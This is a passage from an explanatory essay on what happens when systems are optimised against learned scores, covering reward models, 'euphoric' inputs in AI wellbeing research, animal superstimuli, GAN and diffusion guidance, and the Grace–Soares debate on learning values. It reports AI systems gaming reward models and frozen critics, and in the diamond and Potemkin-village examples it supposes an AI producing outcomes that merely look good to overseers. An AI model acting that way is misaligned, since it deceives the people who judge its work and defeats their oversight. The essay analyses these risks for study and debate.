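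The ten models also disagreed with one another. For a further comparison, Christian and colleagues used a website where more than 12,000 volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of about 7,500 things. They asked the models to score the same things as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. From the correlations they report, two reward models would order a random pair the same way about 78 per cent of the time on average, but a model and the volunteers only about 65 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. "Unconditional love" came first for five models, "Sports bra" for another and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. Some items had very different ranks:

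| Item | Volunteers' rank | Average rank across models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Black people | 202.5 | 6,591 |

The volunteers may not represent people in general. They also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, about which of two things they ranked higher. These differences could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not why the models ranked "Black people" so low.

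When the question asked for the worst thing ever, unpleasant words scored higher, as they should, but a few answers, such as "sonder" and "depends", scored well for both best and worst. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After allowing for how positive each word was, this bias remained in five of the ten models for "greatest" and in eight for "worst".

Longer answers are too numerous to check one by one, so Christian and colleagues used gradients to suggest which tokens to swap. For the two-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" alone scored about 4.6, and adding the pairs of asterisks that produce bold type roughly doubled the score, to about 9.0. For a longer answer to a prompt asking for the best thing ever, the search produced "authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" This is warm and on topic, but no person would write it as an answer. In these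 examples, the winning text looks less like good writing when the search has more ways to add high-scoring features.

### Smiley faces in the noise

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) applied the same idea to language models' own preferences. Richard Ren and colleagues wanted to measure "functional wellbeing" in 56 models, meaning the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything. In the main procedure, they showed a model records of two conversations, presented as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad" (described in Williams, 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*).

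From many such choices they estimated a *utility* for each experience, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ that allows for inconsistent answers. In this kind of model, the probability of choosing A over B is Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 1, an experience whose average utility is two points higher is chosen about 92 per cent of the time.

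The researchers then searched for inputs that a model would prefer to everything else, which they called *euphorics*. For images, they used gradient ascent from noise. According to a walk-through of the paper, *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), the search ran for 500 steps on models from the Qwen family, which accept both images and text. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the score started at about −2, passed the best natural image's score around step 75 and levelled off near 4.5.

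People see only colourful static in the finished images, but the models described kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby and, as the Center for AI Safety reports, "smiley faces". Yudkowsky's imagined machine had to make smiley faces, whereas this search did not need to produce any that a person could see.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* also describes a test in which a model ranked 30 images alongside 644 written descriptions. The euphoric images ranked above at least 97 per cent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". In another test, a model chose repeatedly among four unlabelled options and saw an image after each choice. One option led to euphoric images. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose that option between 61 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

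Text can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write passages a model would prefer. One passage written for a Qwen model lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a warm cup of tea, and ends with a series of words such as "safe, loved, happy, content". The Center for AI Safety reports that models preferred descriptions of this kind, such as one of a cosy afternoon, to curing cancer.

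That passage came from a restricted search. *When Will Enough Be Enough?* (theposthumanist, 2026), a blog post arguing that such models already deserve moral consideration, explains that the researchers required some texts to describe situations that could plausibly happen. These texts came out as idyllic human scenes. Without the requirement, the highest-scoring texts "didn't look human at all", though the post gives no examples. If this account is accurate, the requirement kept the search among things that people recognise, as Fort and Whitaker's layers did for images, although a pleasant afternoon still ranked above a cure for cancer.

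It is easy to read too much into the comparison with cancer, because a model's answer to a forced choice between two inputs does not show which outcome it would bring about if it could. A person might truthfully say that an afternoon with friends made her happier than a headline about a medical breakthrough, and still think the breakthrough mattered far more. In what the researchers call contrived settings, models did choose a euphoric text over saving a human life. That result is harder to explain in this way, though it was also a stated choice about an imaginary case.

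### What the euphorics measure

The researchers' main evidence that the images affect something general is that several measures moved together. They optimised only the choices between pairs, but *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that a model's rating of its own happiness also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and its writing became more cheerful. Its scores on standard ability tests barely changed, so the images had not simply confused it.

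Misperception may explain part of this. If the static makes the model's visual system register kittens and smiling families, the model will prefer the image, report being happier and write more cheerfully, just as it might after seeing a real photograph of kittens. The fault would then lie in what the model sees, and its preferences could be quite ordinary. The images also have little or no effect on other models, which suggests that they depend on quirks of one network. Misperception doesn't explain the results for the texts, which the model reads correctly.

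Williams argues that such tests do not distinguish feelings from several related possibilities. A model might have preferences without finding anything pleasant, hold beliefs about what is good, or keep track of how the assistant character it plays would feel, as an actor does with a character in pain. Williams accepts that the models contain internal states that respond systematically to good and bad situations. Ren and colleagues could predict a model's choices from its internal activity with 82.9 per cent accuracy, almost as well as from a model fitted to the choices themselves (84.6 per cent). But Williams considers having such states a weak requirement, which ordinary preferences or judgements would also meet. The measures also agree only loosely. Across 42 models, self-ratings and pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.47, so each accounts for less than a quarter of the variation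 in the other.

Jeff Sebo, who directs the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy at New York University, raised a similar doubt. He told Gioino (2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*) that the models might be expressing actual feelings or only "playing a character", and recommended taking functional wellbeing seriously but not yet literally. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) defends this kind of research but sets conditions for it, including that a supposed state should predict what the model does outside the setting that produced the state.

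This dispute matters a great deal for how people should treat the models, but less for the smiling-faces argument, because the highest-scoring image was static that people would not value, whatever the score measures. The Center for AI Safety itself warns that "blindly maximizing AI preferences" is unlikely to produce outcomes people want. Here the researchers maximised the score, so the result doesn't show whether an AI system acting in the world would push its own preferences to such extremes.

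### Gulls, beetles and beer bottles

Animals can also respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one. Biologists call such an object a *superstimulus*. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked about a quarter more often at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

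Tinbergen's gull work has also needed correcting, though the best-known problem is in a different experiment, on the colour of the spot. In his original counts, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. He suspected that they had grown used to the red spot because they saw it more often during the tests, so he adjusted the figures using a small follow-up experiment. His later accounts presented the adjusted results without explaining the adjustment. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment without the flaw in 2009 and found that chicks do prefer red.

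Jack Hailman's work in the 1960s is more relevant to machines that learn. He found that newly hatched laughing gulls pecked at very crude models, but older chicks that had been fed by their parents were more selective and preferred realistic heads. Experience had narrowed the range of things they pecked at, as Hibbard hoped it would narrow the category of people for a machine that keeps relearning it. But the chicks could learn from the fact that a rod never fed them, while a machine rewarded directly by the recogniser's score would receive no such correction.

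In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like the females but much larger, and had small bumps near the base that reflected light in a similar way. The males ignored a wine bottle of a different brown. One stayed on a beer bottle while ants attacked him. Nobody had designed the bottles to attract beetles, so a recogniser's errors can matter even when nobody is searching for objects that trigger them, if the world changes enough to include one.

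### Images for single neurons

Neuroscientists can now search for superstimuli deliberately. They cannot calculate a gradient for a living neuron, so Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo (2019) trained an artificial network to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to pictures. They used gradient ascent to generate images with high predicted responses, then showed those images to the monkeys. Many recording sites responded more strongly than to any natural image in the experiment. The generated images were abstract swirls and textures.

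Carlos Ponce and colleagues (2019) studied neurons at a later stage of visual processing, some of which respond mainly to faces. They used a generator trained on photographs to make images, showed them to a monkey and bred new images from those that made a neuron fire most. The winning images often excited the neuron more than any of a large set of photographs did. Some contained distorted faces or parts of bodies, and others had shapes and colours that were hard to name.

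Researchers have since extended the method to people, using brain scans instead of electrodes. In 2021 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues built models of three areas of the human brain, including one that responds mainly to faces, and searched for the images that each model predicted would excite its area most. For the face area, these images looked like faces. In 2023 Zijin Gu and colleagues showed artificial images of this kind to volunteers in a scanner. In one face area near the front of the temporal lobe, the best artificial images produced a stronger response than the best natural ones.

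Brains therefore contain detectors that respond most strongly to something other than the natural object. But when a strange image excites a monkey's face neuron, the monkey need not mistake it for a face, because many other neurons also affect what it sees and does. Hibbard's 2001 design has no comparable check on its recogniser. The faces were also recognisable partly because Ratan Murty's group, like Ponce and colleagues, made its artificial images with a generator trained on photographs, which would rarely produce the static that fooled AlexNet.

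## Do models that copy human examples escape the problem?

A generator trained on photographs of faces hardly ever produces static, because it makes new images that resemble its examples rather than searching for the image that a recogniser scores highest. If an AI system could learn human values in the same way, the smiling-faces argument might not apply to it.

### The missing nose

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argued for something like this while listing gaps in the usual case that superhuman AI would ruin the future. She thought that Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value, which remove a whole component such as boredom, implied little about smaller errors. By that standard human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face.

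Networks that learn faces from photographs do not leave out the nose. Grace printed eight faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, without picking them for quality, to show how rarely anything is obviously wrong. She wrote that a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She guessed that in 2009 the plan had seemed closer to writing values down, and that people had kept Yudkowsky's conclusion without revising it for systems that learn from data.

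Eight good faces are weak evidence about rare failures. Even if three in ten of the site's faces were deformed, a random sample of eight would contain only good ones about once in 17 tries. Grace had evidently looked at more than eight, because she admitted to once seeing a face made of neon green goo. She expected that engineers could make such failures very rare if they wanted to.

Grace also asked how close to human values an AI would have to come. People probably differ in their values even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. So the values a person could live with form a region, and an AI with values inside that region would be no worse for that person than a future run by other people. Grace used d for the distance between the AI's values and those in its training. More training examples make d smaller. She thought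 d might well be very small, unless the system understands its situation and merely pretends to have the intended goals, in which case d could be any size. People also seem to learn many of their values from examples, so the differences among them may come from a similar process.

Grace said she could not describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. One reader suggested an AI trained by negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Once powerful enough, it might end suffering by killing everybody. This looks more like a face with no nose than a small error, because the AI gives no weight to anything good in life. But the omission would come from the trainers, and an AI that learned their values perfectly would reproduce it.

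Ege Erdil, a researcher who discussed the essay with Ronny Fernandez in a recorded conversation, disliked measuring the difference between two sets of values with one number. Fernandez proposed defining it as how much more you would value a universe arranged entirely to suit you than one arranged entirely to suit the other party. Both expected this difference to be very large even between the two of them. That would be a problem for the claim that small differences are harmless but, like the argument that Carlsmith examined, it would also count against most human strangers.

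### Typical, likeliest and best

Soares replied to the argument about faces with "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that an AI can figure out what a face is, but that if you ask it for the most facelike thing possible, the result is not very human.

A commenter under the essay called this confused and wrote that a machine-learning researcher would take the request to mean using the generator's most probable random inputs. You can do that by setting all the inputs to zero. The commenter posted the result from a version of StyleGAN, the kind of network behind the website, and it was an ordinary human face. Another commenter answered that this was the wrong test, because someone who wants to write a really good essay cares about which essay is best by her standard of quality, not which is most likely.

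The two commenters were talking about different things, and a generator normally does neither. A biased coin shows how all three differ. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and someone flips it 100 times, winning a pound whenever heads comes straight after tails.

| Sequence | Probability | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 6.5 × 10^-23 | £0 |
| One particular sequence with 60 heads | 5.9 × 10^-30 | about £24 on average |
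| Tails, heads, tails, heads, and so on | 1.0 × 10^-31 | £50 |

All heads is the most likely sequence, about 11 million times more likely than any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are more than 10^28 sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100 heads. The number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97 per cent of the time. A machine that had run the experiment a thousand times a second since the Big Bang would have had about a 3 per cent chance of producing all heads. The sequence that wins the most money is even less likely. Sampling gives a mixed sequence worth about £24, maximising probability gives all heads, and maximising the winnings gives strict alternation.

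Text behaves in a similar way. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words. Each extra word lowers that product, so the most likely text overall tends to be extremely short. Among passages of 200 words, repetitive ones have an advantage. Suppose each word of ordinary prose has a probability of about one in ten, given the words before it. A 200-word passage then has a probability of about 10^-200. Now suppose another passage repeats a single word 200 times, and the first ten copies have a probability of one in a hundred each. By then the pattern is established, and the model gives each further copy a probability of 99 per cent. The whole passage has a probability of about 10^-21, far higher than that of any particular passage of good prose. Ari Holtzman and colleagues reported in 2019 that methods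 which search for high-probability text produce loops like this, and that the probability of a repeated phrase rises with each repetition.

StyleGAN's zero-input face escapes this problem because the network has learned to turn almost any input into a face, not because the likeliest image is always ordinary. Isola (2021), in *Generative data as a substrate for visual analysis*, shows the generator as a function that turns z, random numbers drawn from bell curves, into an image x. StyleGAN uses 512 of these numbers. The list of 512 zeros is the densest single point, about 10^111 times as dense as a typical list, yet random drawing would never come near it. The same is true of all heads, but that sequence is itself the output, whereas the zeros are only an input.

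The most likely input also doesn't necessarily produce the most likely picture. As a third commenter pointed out, finding that picture would require adding up all the inputs that lead to it. The zero-input face is therefore good evidence that the generator is well behaved, but it provides almost no evidence about the most likely picture and none about the picture a critic would score highest.

### When the critic stops learning

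StyleGAN does have a critic, because it is a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Engineers train two networks against each other. The critic, called the *discriminator*, learns to tell photographs from generated images, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as photographs.

In theory, the best possible discriminator gives an image the score p/(p + g), where p is how common that image is among the photographs and g is how common it is among the generator's outputs. Suppose half the photographed faces have glasses, but only a fifth of the generated faces do. Faces with glasses score 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71, and faces without score 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.38. The generator can raise its average score by making more faces with glasses.

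If the discriminator keeps learning, this corrects itself. If the generator put glasses on every face, faces with glasses would score only 0.33, while bare faces would score 1. The two networks can settle only where half the generated faces wear glasses and both kinds score 0.5. But if someone freezes the discriminator at the start, faces with glasses keep scoring 0.71. The generator then does best by putting glasses on every face, which maximises its score but no longer copies the human examples.

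The problem is worse than the glasses example for images that appear neither among the photographs nor among the generator's outputs. For these, p and g are both zero, so the formula is undefined. The score that a real discriminator gives to static is an accident of its training, and a generator that keeps learning against a frozen discriminator has many chances to find images that happen to score well. Erdil described this outcome in the conversation. He said the generator finds some defect in the discriminator and concentrates on exploiting it, producing images that people can see are wrong. He had also heard a talk about designing proteins by training a network to predict a useful property and then searching for the input with the highest prediction, and he said the search produced garbage.

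One reader asked why anybody would freeze the discriminator, since nobody who wants good pictures does so. The reader thought Erdil was attacking a design that engineers had already abandoned. Erdil replied that engineers avoid freezing the discriminator because they know it fails, and that this failure was the point he was making.

Both are right about image generators, but elsewhere training against a frozen critic is routine. In the overoptimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues, for example, the language model learned from a fixed reward model. Engineers often work this way because new human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect. A discriminator doesn't need them, since the photographs already exist and the generator supplies the fakes, but updating a reward model that judges advice requires people to compare new answers.

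Whether Grace's analogy holds therefore depends on how an AI learns values. The website's faces have noses partly because a critic kept correcting the generator throughout its training. The comparison would be fair if an AI learned values with a critic that did the same, but if people trained the critic once and then left it unchanged, the frozen discriminator would be a better comparison.

### Turning up the guidance

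*Diffusion models*, which have largely replaced GANs for making pictures from captions, have no discriminator to freeze. Engineers add random noise to photographs and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and repeatedly remove a little of the noise the network predicts.

The network's predictions are equivalent to the direction in which the probability of the (noisy) image rises fastest. In one simple version of the method, each step replaces the image x with

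x + η∇log p(x) + √(2η)z

where p(x) is the probability density of the image, η is the step size and z is fresh random noise. Without the last term, this is gradient ascent with probability as the score, and it would climb towards a likeliest image. The added noise is what keeps it among typical ones. Rafał Karczewski, Markus Heinonen and Vikas Garg tried the climb in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024). They steered image models towards outputs of unusually high probability and got blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training photographs contained no cartoons. So the likeliest image can be as untypical as 100 heads in a row, though a cartoon is much easier to recognise than static.

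A plain diffusion model produces any kind of picture it has learned, so people need a way to ask for a particular one. The usual method is *classifier-free guidance*. The same network learns to predict noise both with the caption and without it. When it makes a picture, each step uses

u + w(c − u)

where u is the prediction without the caption, c is the prediction with it and w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 the caption has no effect. At w = 1 the model simply samples pictures that go with the caption. Above 1 it exaggerates whatever difference the caption makes.

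Guidance roughly changes how often a picture appears from p(x) to p(x) × p(caption | x)^w, where p(caption | x) is how confidently the model would match the picture to the caption. Suppose the caption is "a happy person", and faint natural smiles are 100 times as common in photographs as huge staged grins, but the model matches a faint smile to the caption with a probability of 0.5 and a grin with a probability of 0.9.

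| Guidance weight | Faint smiles for each staged grin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 56 |
| 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.0008 |

Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had a default weight of 7.5. In this example, that weight makes grins nearly as common as faint smiles, and a weight of 20 leaves almost nothing but grins. The model still encodes how common each kind of smile is, but the caption counts for so much more that the result is close to maximising the match with the caption.

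The factor p(x) is why ordinary guidance does not produce static. Even if the model matched some patch of static to the caption with complete certainty, at a weight of 7.5 the static would gain only a factor of about 2.2 over the grin, too little to make up for how improbable it is as a photograph. At very high weights the approximation becomes inaccurate, and pictures tend to have harsh contrast and garish colours. In 2022 Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, who introduced the method, found that weak guidance produced sets of images closer to real photographs, while strong guidance produced less varied images that another classifier labelled more confidently.

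GANs have a related adjustment called *truncation*, which makes outputs more typical instead of matching them more closely to a caption. In BigGAN, engineers redraw any random input that falls too far from zero. In StyleGAN, they move each face's internal description partway towards that of the average face. The faces become more consistently convincing but less varied, and at the extreme every input gives the same face. Published examples of StyleGAN's faces often used truncation, so they may make the model look better than it is.

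Both adjustments suggest that a system could plan by learning what realistic plans look like, as an image model learns realistic pictures, and then using guidance to steer towards plans that people would rate highly. One of Soares's critics defended this design in the comments. Michael Janner and colleagues had built a planner of this kind for simulated robots and mazes earlier in 2022. The critic argued that steering too strongly would produce an unrealistic plan that fails when somebody tries it, the counterpart of a grotesque face. He also admitted that a planner might learn what is realistic better than it learns what is good. It would then produce realistic plans for bad outcomes, like an image model that returns a realistic photograph of a corpse when somebody has asked for a happy child.

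His opponent thought that the safeguard makes outputs realistic by keeping the system close to what is already common. This does little harm with faces, because they are common in photographs. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would make nightmarish faces, if any, when guided to produce them. The debate doesn't mention anyone trying this, but it is a fair test of the design. A planner built this way would be in the same position if asked to cure a disease that nobody has cured, because its training examples would contain no successful plan.

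### Good faces and good worlds

Fernandez had thought the sections on values were the best part of the essay. He said he put the chance of disaster from human-level AI at 60 or 70 per cent, or higher. Erdil was less worried than Grace but considered those sections the weakest. By the end of the conversation, Fernandez saw a difference between faces and values, which he credited to Erdil. People recognise faces almost perfectly, so an image that looks like a face to everybody is almost certainly one. They are much worse at recognising a good world, or a plan that leads to one.

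His example was an AI that has to keep a diamond safe in a room. If a thief tampers with the camera, the room can look exactly as it should even though the diamond is gone. A system that learns from people's verdicts would learn to approve of whatever they approve of, including such cases. Learning what people accept is much the same as learning what is really there when the subject is faces, but with values the two can differ, however well the system learns.

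This gets worse as people ask for harder things, as some invented figures show. Suppose one ordinary plan in 100 is excellent, and one in 1,000 only looks excellent. If a system samples from the plans that look excellent, about 91 per cent of them really are. Now suppose people want something so difficult that only one plan in a million achieves it, while one in 1,000 only appears to. Only about one in 1,000 of the plans that look successful is genuine, and the rest are superficial imitations. This happens even though the system just copies the kind of plan people would approve, and doesn't search for mistakes in their judgement. One commenter compared this to a Potemkin village, the fake settlement of Russian legend, and wrote that if you ask for something very hard, fooling you needs to be at least as hard as doing it.

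Erdil also worried about rare mistakes. He guessed that one or two in a million of the website's faces would look very unrealistic. A bad portrait does no harm, and engineers can correct the model when they see one. But a good average does not limit the damage from the worst case. A system that makes a million decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. To show how hard it is to make a system highly reliable, he cited the AI safety group Redwood Research, which tried to stop a language model from ever writing that somebody got hurt. The project reduced such cases but, as Erdil told it, came nowhere near eliminating them.

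Fernandez answered that he would feel much happier with that kind of AI than with the kind he expected. He said there is a big difference between a system that acts well 99.9999 per cent of the time and one whose every action serves a horrible goal. His argument was stronger, at least about Grace's conclusion, because she had claimed only that a system might come close enough, and a future with occasional disasters is bad in a different way from a galaxy of molecular smiley faces. Erdil himself expected failures in which some important human value gets distorted and civilisation is corrupted as a result, rather than a simple maximiser that turns the universe into one kind of object.

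The two men did agree that complexity alone is not the obstacle. Erdil said that networks learn complicated functions all the time, and he denied that anybody had based their worries on the belief that they couldn't. Other commenters disputed this, pointing to *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of getting a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Erdil thought the trouble starts when something powerful optimises a slightly wrong function and nobody can correct it. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, doubted that a capable agent would choose its plans by maximising its own concepts. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein published their own reply, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), seven weeks after the essay appeared.

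### Doing better than the examples

Erdil saw two difficulties with building only systems that copy people, even if copying is safer than maximising. First, a system that has learned only what people would do in each situation is limited to plans people would think of, and it will repeat their mistakes, although it may work much faster and more cheaply. Second, some things people do are themselves dangerous. A quantilizer that draws from ordinary human actions might draw "build a machine that maximises something", because a person could well try that.

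The first difficulty does not always hold, because a model can sometimes outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network to imitate chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, which is a beginner's level. When the network always played the move it rated most probable, it performed at a level of about 1,500. This works because weak players make different mistakes. Suppose 40 per cent of them find the best move in some position, and the rest are split evenly among six bad moves. A network that samples from these moves will play the best one 40 per cent of the time, as the players do, but a network that takes the most likely move will always play the best one. Maximising probability helps here because the network is choosing a single move and no one mistake is more common than the best move. If most beginners made the same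 mistake, the network would make it too. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 gained no such advantage, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that those players' games were not varied enough.

Larger gains have come from training models to maximise a score. In 2017 DeepMind compared two versions of its Go program. One had learned to predict the moves of human experts, and the other, AlphaGo Zero, had learned to win only by playing against itself. The first was better at predicting human moves, but within a day of training the second could beat it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a language model trained mainly to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

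Researchers disagree about how far this second kind of training goes beyond copying. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. Models with the extra training did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems. This suggests the reward mostly taught the models to produce reliably what they could already produce occasionally. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained for much longer, on more varied tasks, and reported solutions to problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Together these results make it hard to argue that a system that starts by copying people can never do more than they can. They support a narrower version of Erdil's claim, that going far beyond the examples takes some kind of selection or reward.

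Training with a reward again raises the question of how to score the model's work. Go has fixed rules for who has won, and a short program can check the answer to a competition problem. DeepSeek used simple rules like these instead of learned reward models at that stage, because its engineers had found that models learned to exploit reward models during large-scale training. Nobody has a rule for checking whether a life or a society has gone well. To do better than its human examples at goals like these, a system needs either people who keep judging its work or a critic that has learned from people.

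## Does looking right go with being right in generated images, video and text?

Grace's argument relied on generated faces that look right, but when a picture looks right, people usually assume other things about it too. They assume that a portrait shows a real person and that film of a falling ball shows how balls fall. Similarly, they assume that someone who can define a word can use it. Models that mainly imitate human examples can reproduce the look of those examples without making these assumptions true. Researchers have tested how often this happens with faces, video and text.

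### Faces

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 White American adults 100 faces each and asked which were real. Half were photographs and half came from StyleGAN2, all taken from a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid. None of the generated faces had obvious flaws, and each had a matching photograph with a similar posture and expression.

Participants called 65.9 per cent of the generated faces human, but only 51.1 per cent of the real ones. If they had seen no difference, the two figures would have been about the same. They must have been responding to some difference, but mistaking signs of a generated face for signs of a real one.

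To find the difference, the researchers asked 610 other people to rate the faces on 14 qualities, without telling them that any were generated. The generated faces were rated as better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable, all of which made viewers more likely to call a face human. They were also more average, as Miller and colleagues had predicted, because a generator tends to reproduce whatever is most common in its examples. Viewers didn't use averageness to judge whether a face was real. A classifier given only the ratings distinguished real faces from generated ones with 94 per cent accuracy, so people could see the relevant features but didn't know how they differed between real and generated faces.

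The effect may be limited to White faces. Miller and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found that viewers had called 69.5 per cent of generated White faces human, compared with 52.2 per cent of real ones. For all other faces, the figures were 50.5 and 51.3 per cent. About 69 per cent of the photographs used to train StyleGAN2 showed White people, and the researchers think this imbalance explains the difference. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a generator on a balanced collection.

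Their supplemental materials also compare how "genuinely happy" the people looked. The generated faces averaged 51.0 out of 100 and the real ones 55.2. The gap was not significant in the analysis that compared faces instead of raters, so it is only weak evidence that generated smiles look less genuine than real ones.

Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes a more recent study with newer generators, in which 169 people judged whether 96 faces of varied race, gender and age were real or generated. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time. Faces from a diffusion model seemed less realistic than those from an older GAN. But when another group rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7, the diffusion faces averaged 4.70, the GAN faces 4.36 and the real faces 4.03. Choosing profile pictures for looking trustworthy would therefore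 tend to favour generated faces over real ones.

University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that typical viewers spotted 31 per cent of faces made by StyleGAN3, while people with exceptional face-recognition ability spotted 41 per cent. University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* reports that, after a few minutes of training, other participants from these two groups spotted 51 and 64 per cent respectively. These figures cover only the generated faces, so they are not comparable with Lancaster's 58.4 per cent. A viewer who called every face real would spot no fakes but would still be right about half of an evenly mixed set.

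People can also learn which signs to ignore. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a course that raised people's accuracy from below chance to above it in tests with more than 600 participants. Part of the course teaches them to disregard smooth skin and smiling. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that participants took smooth skin as a sign of AI, although the real and generated faces differed little in smoothness.

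For a casual viewer, generators have largely closed the gap in appearance between generated and real pictures. But better imitation can't make a generated picture a record of a real person, which matters when someone relies on it as evidence. *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* tested pictures of the results of dental treatment. Most participants (63.2 per cent) took the AI versions for real, and the AI versions also scored higher for attractiveness, at 69.2 compared with 53.9 for real results. Neither figure measures whether treatment would give a patient the smile in the picture, which is what she wants to know.

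### What happens next in a video

Unlike a portrait, a generated video can go wrong in how one moment follows from another. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, built a test of this called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, twice each and from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description, and has to generate the next five seconds.

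The score compares the pixels of the generated and real films, and where, when and how much things move in them. The basic measure of movement is the area where both films show movement divided by the area where either does. If a generated ball's path is as large as the real one but only half of it lies in the right place, the overlap is one third. Two real takes of the same experiment also differ, with an average overlap of 0.678, so the researchers scaled the total score so that a second real take would get 100 points.

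The best of the eight models scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. When the researchers showed a language model pairs of real and generated videos, it correctly identified Sora's only 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a video made by another generator, Runway Gen 3, every frame looks real but the sequence is impossible. A burning match goes into a glass of water, then a candle appears and the match lights it.

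Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. But with only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong one. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots, which is more a failure to follow instructions than to model physics. The study still shows that a model can make realistic videos while getting the physics badly wrong.

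Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear or false descriptions for 69 of the test's 198 videos. One description left out how fast a tennis ball was moving towards a duck, which a still frame can't show. In 59 videos, the score also counted movement unrelated to the experiment. They fixed these problems, revised the scoring and tested six newer models, each starting from a single frame.

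| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The gap is narrowing but still large. The best single-frame model scored 22.8 on the original test in January 2025, so 35.4 is an improvement. The highest score Rädsch and colleagues cite for any system on that test is 62.6.

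Sora 2's results show how much the score can depend on things other than physics. In October 2025 it scored 42.8 in a single run of the original test, but by April 2026 it scored only 12.7. Better descriptions alone raised the later result to 25.3, largely because they stopped the camera from moving when it should have stayed still. A low score may therefore reflect camera movement as much as physics. Even a model with perfect physics could lose points by showing a possible outcome that differed from the one filmed.

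There is also evidence that video models learn more than appearances. In 2025 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues, including three of the five creators of Physics-IQ, reported that Google's Veo 3 could do many tasks it had not been trained for. Given a picture and an instruction, it could outline objects, detect edges and show how someone might use a tool. It could also solve small mazes by generating a video of something moving through them. It solved 78 per cent of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten attempts, while its predecessor solved 14 per cent. A model that had learned only how surfaces look probably could not do this. But someone using a video to predict an accident needs the first attempt to be right.

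### Errors of imitation

When Motamed and colleagues gave a model called Lumiere film of a red pool table, it turned the table green, the colour of most pool tables, as soon as it started generating. Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this tendency in video models trained on simple simulated objects. The models predicted motion very well in cases similar to their training examples, but failed in other cases, where they tended to copy the nearest example. Similarity in colour counted for more than similarity in size, speed or shape. If every blue object in training had been a square, a blue ball might turn into a square as it moved.

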